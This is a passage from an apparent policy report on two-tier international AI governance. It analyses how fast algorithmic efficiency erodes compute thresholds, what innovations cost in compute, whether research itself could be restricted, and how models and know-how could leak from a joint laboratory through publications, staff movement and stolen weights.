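A waiting period could make the threshold in a two-tier regime easier to manage, but it could not replace the threshold, because a capped developer would still eventually reach any level. If capped developers had to wait before using their best models for research, their methods would improve more slowly, and governments would have more time between the threshold cuts needed to offset those improvements. Applied to the joint laboratory, the same rule could give supervisors time to examine each model before it helped design the next,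 which a cap on other developers does not do. The waiting period would also be easier to adjust than the threshold, since an agency could extend it from 60 days to 120 without making any existing model illegal.

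## Whether the tiers stay apart as methods improve

Governments that want to keep the ceiling where it is must lower the threshold as quickly as methods improve. Estimates of that speed range from a factor of about 3 per year to a factor of about 60.

### How soon the ceiling reaches a dangerous level

Let C be the threshold in FLOP, and let g be the factor by which the capped developers' methods become more efficient each year. A developer that trains right up to the threshold has an effective compute of C now, C × g after one year and C × g² after two. After t years,

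ceiling = C × gᵗ

Suppose that a dangerous system, such as one that could automate AI research, would take D FLOP to train with today's methods. Capped developers can lawfully build it once C × gᵗ equals D. Solving for t gives

t = log(D ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

If D is 100 times C, they get there in about 4.2 years when g is 3, 2 years when g is 10, and 1.1 years when g is 60.

To prevent this, governments would have to divide the threshold by g every year. If g is 3, a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall 81-fold in four years, to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for faster progress. Its last column shows how long 100 chips would take to complete a run at the new threshold if each chip does 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

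| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the ceiling rises 100-fold | What a 10²⁷ threshold must become after four years | Time for 100 chips to train at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10²³ FLOP | About 6 days |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 6 minutes |

Progress as fast as the bottom row assumes may well run out of easy improvements long before four years have passed, so that row is not a forecast. But even in the middle row, the threshold would be very hard to enforce, since a small company could exceed it in a week with hardware that fits in one room. Barnett explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that as compute requirements fall, governments have to lower the threshold for the data centres they already monitor, and dangerous training eventually fits on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.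 If a single consumer graphics card were enough, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Slow progress shrinks clusters too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if compute requirements fall threefold each year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

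A low starting threshold adds less time than one might expect, because t grows with the logarithm of D ÷ C. MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1,000 times lower than the 10²⁷ of Intelsat for AGI. That difference adds 6.3 years if g is 3, 3 years if g is 10 and only 1.7 years if g is 60. Slowing the discovery of better methods also helps. If governments could cut g from 10 to 3, a hundredfold gap would last about twice as long. The halt treaty restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason, whereas MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would leave capped developers free to look for better methods.

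Cheaper chips let more developers reach the ceiling. They do not raise it, because the threshold is set in operations rather than dollars. The computing a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that costs $400 million today would cost about $140 million in four years. Regulators would then have more firms to watch even if the threshold never moved.

### Where the range of 3 to 60 comes from

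The low figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or factors of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and other researchers' estimate of about 3 times, derived from the falling price of using open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests, estimates about 6 times, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

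The 2024 study's estimate is probably too low for current methods because it covers only pre-training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress.

The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, the halt treaty's lead author. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of general capability. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The slope shows how quickly the necessary compute fell. A weighted average of the slopes gave about a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median was 16-fold.

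These numbers measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers can reproduce, with few resources, what a leader has already done. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows that the goal is achievable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on text generated by the leader's model. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it concerns how much further better methods take the leading developer. The catch-up rate matters more for the ceiling, since the joint laboratory would normally build a dangerous system first and governments would want to know how soon other developers could build one too.

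Critics have found several weaknesses in Scher's estimate. Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and the slopes vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this method has occasionally produced absurd rates, some as high as 30,000 times a year. Scher also chose the weights in the average by judgement, which is a good reason to prefer the median.

The result can also depend on an inefficient starting model. Epoch AI scores models on its own capability index and estimates their training compute. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored 147 with perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six and a half months later, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 148 with about 6 × 10²⁴, or 86 times less. But GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, had scored 150 with perhaps 7 × 10²⁵, only 11 times more than Kimi K2.5. Most of the 86-fold fall therefore seems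 to reflect Grok 4's inefficiency rather than later discoveries. Scher tested this objection by removing the two models critics most suspected, one of them Grok 4's predecessor. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so inefficient models explain only part of the result.

Another complaint is that newer models use more compute on each answer, which isn't included in training compute. Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it reasoned at length before answering. The longer reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain, because the raw versions of the two models, before any training to reason this way, were about equally capable. It is harder to tell how much of newer models' improvement comes from developers tuning them to the tests.

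After allowing for these problems and for other research, Scher's best guess is about 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's essay, the remaining source for Barnett's range, gives a guess of 10 times a year, with an interval from 2 to 50. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, few tests stay useful for long, and a critic has argued that one of Epoch AI's studies might overstate the rate of growth ninefold.

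Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, help to reconcile the numbers. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using a statistical model to separate the effect of larger training runs from improvements that every developer shared and from advantages that belonged to one developer. Shared improvements made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, or a little over 3 times a year. But among the major developers, the least compute needed to reach a certain modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 7 times a year. With small developers included, it fell close to 8,000-fold, or about 90 times a year. Measuring shared progress thus gives a number near the bottom of Barnett's range, while following the most efficient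 model at each moment gives a much higher one.

### Progress on a fixed budget

All these estimates come from years when developers kept buying more compute. Capped developers could not enlarge their training runs, so their methods might improve more slowly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from a model one at a time and measured the loss. In small training runs, these innovations and others from the literature together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold.

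Much of the difference comes from methods that help more as runs get larger. The biggest example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In one comparison reported in Epoch AI's essay, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

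A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap between C and D would last 11 years instead of 4. This would help a two-tier regime greatly, but the experiments do not justify relying on it. They used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times less than even MAGIC's cap, and extrapolated to 10²³. A capped developer would already work at a scale where transformers do very well. The experiments also left out better data and training after pre-training.

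Better data may matter more than better algorithms. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The designs of the two models do not differ enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the gain to careful filtering of training text and to text written by other models. Some of those are stronger models, whose text capped developers might not be able to use.

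For capped developers who had no access to the joint laboratory's models, a rate between 3 and 10 times a year seems most plausible. Rates near 60 times a year probably require a stronger model to learn from. AI systems that do more of the research could raise all of these rates, and the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 suggests that this may have begun. Governments that planned their cuts around a rate of 3 times a year would be taking a considerable risk.

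### Why the lead can last

Better methods help the joint laboratory too. If both tiers' methods improve at the same rate, the gain cancels out of the lead. With J for the size of the laboratory's training runs,

lead = (J × gᵗ) ÷ (C × gᵗ) = J ÷ C

If the laboratory's training runs stay at 10²⁷ FLOP and the threshold stays at 10²⁵, the laboratory will still be able to use 100 times as much compute per run as a capped developer in ten years. By then, however, better methods could let any capped developer build a model far more capable than the laboratory's best model today.

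Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown made a similar argument about the ordinary AI market in 2023. They measured efficiency by what a given sum of money could achieve, which counts cheaper chips as well as better methods. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, describes two effects. Under the access effect, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, so the largest investors move further ahead without spending more. By the time a small company can build a system with some dangerous ability, the largest investor has probably discovered a more dangerous one.

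Their model assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods and that nobody's spending changes. They expect the lead to grow if large investors increase their spending faster than others or keep discoveries to themselves. The lead shrinks if leaders publish their weights or if a task has a natural limit. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so even the largest budget could not improve them much. Some dangerous abilities may have such a limit too. If a national developer's model can guide a novice through every step of making a weapon, it remains dangerous even when the joint laboratory's model is 100 times better.

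Whether the lead protects anyone depends on what the laboratory does with it. Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" after the leader discovers an ability and before it spreads to others, when the leader can build defences. In computer security, a stronger model could find and repair flaws before weaker ones exploited them. They warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. If so, a long lead there would do little to offset the growing abilities of developers under the cap.

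A cap would also change how dangerous abilities spread. In the market that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, budgets vary, so followers reach a given level one after another. Under a cap, every developer that can afford to train at the threshold reaches it at about the same time. If training at the threshold costs $400,000, hundreds of organisations could get there within the same few months.

### If the joint laboratory changes course

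The two tiers' methods may improve at different rates. The table starts with the same runs of 10²⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP and shows where the tiers stand after two years if the capped developers' methods improve threefold a year.

| What happens | Laboratory's effective compute | Ceiling | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tiers improve threefold a year | 9 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| The laboratory pauses | 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
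| The laboratory's secret methods improve tenfold a year | 10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 |
| The laboratory also makes its runs five times larger each year | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2,500 |
| Both improve threefold, and governments cut the threshold ninefold | 9 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 900 |

The ceiling is the same in every row except the last. The laboratory's own runs do not change what capped developers can build unless the laboratory shares its methods or models with them.

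The laboratory's lead would shrink during a pause as its rivals' methods improved. If methods improved threefold a year, MacAskill's project, with runs 3 to 10 times larger than its rivals', could pause for between one and two years before they caught up. At 10 times a year it could pause for 6 to 12 months, and at 60 times for 3 to 7 months. Governments could extend the pause by lowering the threshold while it lasted. If they divided the threshold each year by g, the annual improvement in methods, capped developers would not advance, and the laboratory could stay paused for as long as members could enforce the cuts.

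There is good evidence that private methods can add to a lead. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to the amount of compute. Efficiency also varied within companies, by a factor of 41 between models near the top and bottom of the range, so some of what looks like a secret method may be luck or specialisation. A joint laboratory could probably add to its lead by keeping discoveries to itself, but most of its advantage would come from being allowed to use more chips. Capped developers with good private methods could also reach higher performance than their competitors under the same cap, so regulators would have to set the threshold with the most efficient of them in mind.

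Larger runs are the most reliable but most expensive way to extend the lead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the most compute-intensive training runs at about 5 times a year. Two years at that rate would multiply the laboratory's lead by 25. If some methods work better at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the lead would grow even more. But governments would have to pay 25 times as much for each run, less any savings from cheaper chips, and Epoch AI's essay observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

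The laboratory's lead can shrink in time even if its lead in compute stays constant. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, capped developers with a hundredth of the laboratory's compute need 4.2 years to reach its present level. If automated research raises that rate to 60 times a year in both tiers, the compute lead is still a factor of 100, but capped developers need only 13 months. Supervisors who were counting on four years to examine a model would lose most of that time without anyone breaking a rule.

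### How far followers are behind now

The closest thing to a measurement of the lead is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail proprietary ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

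Epoch AI avoids this dependence on release dates by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It found a lag of four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to exceed that of the model it was catching up with. Between 2023 and October 2025 the average was three months. These figures probably understate the gap, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release everything they build. Barry gives a somewhat longer lag for computer hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

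The lag has therefore changed little in almost four years, while models in both groups have improved enormously. The formula for the lead predicts this when both sides improve together, but the past lag is a poor guide to how long the lag would be under a cap.

Today's followers can enlarge their training runs whenever they find the money, but a cap would take that option away. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a weak guess that the overall difference in compute between Chinese and American developers has not changed much over time, and suggests that this is why the difference in capability has not changed much either. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5-fold from larger runs multiplied by 3-fold from better methods), a lag of 93 days corresponds to only a twofold difference in effective compute. The present lag therefore probably understates the lead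 that a joint laboratory with 100 times the compute of its nearest rival could have.

Followers also learn from products that the leaders sell. Epoch AI thinks that distillation can make up for several-fold less compute, though probably not for ten-fold less. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after the first comparable model, with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek probably caught up so quickly because OpenAI had shown that training models to reason worked, and others soon found ways to do it with less compute. If better methods alone explained it, efficiency would have been improving more than 600-fold a year. A laboratory that sold nothing and published nothing would be harder to follow. But today's leaders are all racing, and a joint laboratory that stopped to study its models could lose its entire lead over capped developers.

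Open-weight models are better evidence about the ceiling. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 126. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter as much compute and scored 148, close to GPT-5. If governments had capped training compute at GPT-4's level in 2023 and kept the cap there, a model nearly as capable as GPT-5 would have been lawful less than three years later. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, might not have been able to build it under that cap. Anthropic has accused the company of training on Claude's outputs, and several of the models Moonshot could learn from would have been illegal.

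## How much capped developers can discover on their own

So far, developers have mostly found better methods without very large training runs, relying on much smaller ones. If they needed very large runs, a cap on compute would also slow the growth in what developers can achieve under it.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pre-training innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

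For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculations, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, which spreads the memory a model needs over many chips, took the equivalent of 50 H100s.

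Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under various caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, roughly 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 in 2025. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of methods.

The thresholds in two-tier proposals are much looser than Barnett's caps. His caps cover all the compute or all the chips a researcher may use, whereas MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI limit only the size of a single training run, so a capped developer could run thousands of experiments below the threshold. The most compute-intensive innovation on Barnett's list took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so even MAGIC's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would not have blocked any of the 36 innovations.

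This may change, because research is taking more compute. Among innovations that required a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed roughly doubled. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 and 10²⁷ about seven years later. Governments would meanwhile be lowering the threshold. If it stood at 10²⁷ in 2028 and fell threefold a year, it would equal the compute needed for a typical innovation after about three and a half years. Capped developers might then start to discover less, although they could still divide a large project into many smaller runs.

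The study could underestimate or overestimate how much compute discoveries require. Barnett counts only the experiments reported when a successful method was introduced, which leaves out failed attempts, the earlier research the method built on and most later tests at larger scale. The private innovations of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have taken more compute. The study also excludes reinforcement learning, which has since become a much larger part of training. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

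Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so the half that needed little compute could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

### Methods that need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to measure how much individual innovations help. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at any scale. A compute-dependent advance does little for small models, or even makes them worse, but pays off in large ones. Their measure is

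compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new one

for the same performance. A gain of 2 therefore means that the new method needs half as much compute.

They estimate from published results that the transformer gave a gain of 20 to 50, and that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word, gave a gain of 7 to 11. Both advances are compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they examined gave smaller gains. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, and rotary position embeddings, which tell the model where each word is in a text, each gave a gain of about 1.7.

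They also ran their own experiments on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They added innovations to each model and recorded how soon it matched the unmodified version's final loss. Sparse attention and multi-query attention simplify the step in which a model relates words to one another, and FlashAttention runs that step faster on a chip.

| Innovation | Expected type | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
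|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and, by these figures, did little harm to the larger one, which fits the theory. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the model grew, which fits the theory less well. The larger model's gains for sparse attention and multi-query attention also look wrong, because with either method it reached a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the paper's formula should give a gain of at least 1. Both models were tiny and had less than a tenth of the usual training, so the results are weak evidence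 about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Both studies conclude that limits on compute would not stop progress, but they differ on how much the limits would slow it. Sanderson and colleagues expect hardware controls to slow the most important advances, because the benefits of those advances appear at large scale. Barnett counts the transformer among the innovations that a very strict cap would have allowed. These positions are compatible, since the transformer's inventors needed only small experiments and its advantage grew as later developers built larger models. But such a method is hard to recognise early. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* warns that a compute-dependent method can look unimpressive in small tests, so limits on compute could prevent researchers from discovering it as well as from using it.

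Only methods that work below the threshold matter for the ceiling, however. Capped developers lose nothing by missing a method that pays off only above it, and such a method increases the joint laboratory's lead. Developers can legally test methods that work below the threshold. Under MAGIC's cap, they could try an idea at 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP and see whether the gain grew with compute. Even mixture of experts, whose benefits Sanderson and colleagues think are greatest above 10²³ FLOP, would be within reach.

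To slow research itself, governments would probably have to limit the total compute available for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in methods as depending on that total and on how hard new ideas are to find. In such a model, capping individual runs has little effect if companies can keep buying chips for more experiments.

### Other ways to raise the ceiling

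Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If methods otherwise improve threefold a year, the switch brought about two years of progress at once.

Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that if longer reasoning became dangerous only with a great deal of compute, reasoning at that scale might be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitored. In a two-tier regime, though, capped developers would own large clusters for serving customers, and inspectors checking only for oversized training runs would have no reason to object. More efficient inference makes long reasoning easier to run. In the paper that introduced it, multi-query attention barely changed training speed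 but produced each word about 12 times as fast.

A capped developer could also spend its whole budget on one ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones and considers the possibility that AI gets much better at optimising AI systems without improving at most other work. A regulator who judged models by general capability could miss a model specialised in this way.

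Entirely new ways of learning are the least predictable route. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, and they worry that the next such advance could come with little warning. They note that people learn from far less data than current AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. A cap would also give developers more reason to look for them.

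### When a model below the threshold can do AI research

All these routes become more dangerous if capped developers have models that can do the research. Cunningham and colleagues set out when AI would make its own progress accelerate. Their condition is

s + r × k > 1

Each letter is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent increase in something else:

- s is the direct effect of more efficient methods on the rate at which researchers find further improvements. It is low if the easy ideas have already gone.
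- r is the effect of more capable AI on that rate.
- k is the effect of more efficient methods on AI's capability.

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5, r is 0.8 and k is 0.5. The total is 0.9, so growth gradually slows unless developers add people or compute. If AI becomes more useful in research and r rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The condition assumes that the number of researchers and training compute stay fixed, so it is especially relevant to a capped developer. If it held, the ceiling would rise faster and faster even though nobody trained a larger model.

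Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this point has not yet come. They calculate that reaching it would require each one-point increase on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the increase in productivity per point has been about 9 per cent, according to a rough estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers. But they also find that this effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The acceleration could still stall if experiments needed more compute than developers had, or if AI could not do some essential part of the research.

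The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

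Both statements may be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Outsiders have little data to check whether this is happening. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI has automated.

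A compute threshold would not keep models that can look for better methods out of the lower tier. Companies could continue to train such models if the threshold were 10²⁷ FLOP. If it were 10²⁴ FLOP, they could still use existing ones to look for better methods, provided the treaty allowed those models to stay in use.

Hiding the research would become easier too. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. A secret project needs both experts and chips until AI can do most of the work. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that after that it needs only chips.

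### Restricting the research itself

If developers can still find better training methods under a compute cap, governments could restrict the research itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research, and countries could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

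Such secrecy has precedent. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as restricted from the moment it is created, even when private researchers produce it. Whether this is compatible with free speech is unsettled, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine before the Supreme Court could rule.

Governments could instead try to keep AI from doing the research. One rule Scher suggests would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of its ability to do AI research. Capped developers would then probably have to give up competitive coding assistants, which are among the most useful products they sell.

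Scher lists 28 ways to support or verify restrictions on research. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects. For known companies, Scher favours automated review of their code and what their models are working on. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods, to stop a group from using a secret discovery on a monitored cluster.

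Small projects are the main weakness. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less hardware than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Researchers might be easier to track, as long as people still do most of the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, although about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Under the treaty they propose, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

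A ban could slow progress substantially even if some people broke it. Scher speculatively estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would reduce a threefold annual improvement to about 12 per cent a year, and a system a hundredfold below the dangerous level would take 42 years to reach it instead of about four. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and use AI to do more of the work.

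Restricting research would be particularly harmful in a two-tier regime, whose lower tier is supposed to leave developers free to compete and choose their own research. They could still compete on price and build new applications, but they could improve their general models only with approved methods. A scientist who wanted to study general ways of learning would have to join the joint laboratory or change fields. Over time, fewer people outside the laboratory would understand its work well enough to criticise it. Scher also warns that governments could use some of the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

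A narrower rule would leave small experiments and publication unrestricted but require approval before a developer used a new method in a run near the threshold. Regulators could then lower the threshold to offset the improvement before the method increased what capped developers could build. But companies would have to show inspectors some of their most valuable secrets, and the rule would not stop anyone with a hidden data centre from using published discoveries.

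## How models and know-how could leave the joint laboratory

Capped developers could benefit from the joint laboratory's work by reading its papers, hiring its former staff, stealing its models or learning from its products. A method that gets out lets them build more capable models under the same cap. A stolen model is worse, because the thief gets the result of a training run that it could not lawfully have carried out.

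### Published research, and knowing that something works

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's staff to vet research before sharing it with other scientists, including those from countries that signed the treaty, because safety research can also make systems more powerful. For example, MAGIC might find a way to get today's capabilities from much smaller opaque models, which would be easier to constrain. Anyone who applied the same technique to the largest models could get a far more capable system.

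Keeping a method secret does not hide the fact that it exists. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows the others that a result is possible, and they work hard to repeat it. When Google DeepMind first showed its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, outsiders knew only the broad outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90, with perhaps half the training compute. Epoch AI also gives a second-hand account that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1, though Anthropic may already have been working on something similar.

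A joint laboratory could hardly avoid revealing some of what is possible. If it gave its members a far better tool for designing medicines than anything on the market, every capped developer would learn that such a tool could be built.

Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a developer that learned a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing research. The richest companies also get ideas from the poorer ones by reading their papers.

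In a two-tier regime, the joint laboratory could read everything that capped developers published and publish nothing itself, which would make its lead more secure than any company's is today. The ceiling on capped developers would be less secure than that lead, because a method from the laboratory would raise the ceiling even if it reached them seven months late.

### Staff who move on

Researchers who leave take their knowledge of what worked and what failed, and knowing what failed may be more valuable. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a new hire who knows that a dozen approaches fail can save a great deal of it.

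Hausenloy and colleagues propose checking the backgrounds of MAGIC's scientists, monitoring their lifestyles and screening them for conflicts of interest. Dividing the work into compartments would limit what any one scientist could take away, but it would probably also slow the research. A scientist who sees only one part of a system may also not notice that the whole has become dangerous.

The non-compete clauses look weaker. They would put off many good candidates, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most of them. A treaty might override that law, but it would be much harder to stop a member government from calling its own scientists home and asking what they had learned. Under Intelsat for AGI, know-how could spread without anyone changing employer if the contractor also sold its own models.

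Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. The project did keep the bomb secret from the public, but not from the Soviet Union, its most important rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain had sent to Los Alamos as a partner in the project, gave the Soviets detailed information about the bomb's design.

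### Stolen weights

The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running the copy takes a few chips, whereas training the original took tens of thousands. A model with 10¹² active weights that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. One chip would take about a second to do this at the speed assumed earlier. In practice, the model needs several chips because one cannot hold it all in memory, and they work more slowly than this.

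One leaked copy would immediately put a system from above the threshold into the lower tier. Governments could not undo this by lowering the threshold, because it limits training, not the use of existing models. They would need a separate ban on running such models, like the one in CIGI's framework convention, and inspectors would have to watch every cluster large enough to run one. Barnett thinks this may prove prohibitively difficult and that it would be far easier never to train a catastrophically dangerous model. This is also an argument against exempting a laboratory from the cap.

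The damage would depend on who had the copy. A criminal group with eight chips could run a few instances of the model, while a capped company with a large fleet of chips for serving customers could use a vast number of instances for AI research without starting a training run. Pooling the world's computers under an international organisation would limit this danger, but MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would leave the machines that run models with the companies.

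It is also very hard to prove that a copy no longer exists. During training, many chips hold parts or all of the model, and engineers regularly save intermediate versions. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof logs of these copies would not prove that all of them were gone, because somebody might extract the weights by measuring the hardware from outside, and the developer is best placed to do this. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". If a government caught a capped developer with a stolen model, it could watch the company destroy the drives and still not know whether another copy was left.

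The same problem affects the laboratory's owners. A country that withdrew from the project could not prove that it had kept no models or know-how, and the contractor could not prove this when its contract ended.

A stolen model goes out of date as the laboratory builds better ones. But if the laboratory has paused to study its best system, a thief with a copy of that system has the best system in the world until the pause ends, and can try to improve it.

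### Distillation and the dispute of 2026

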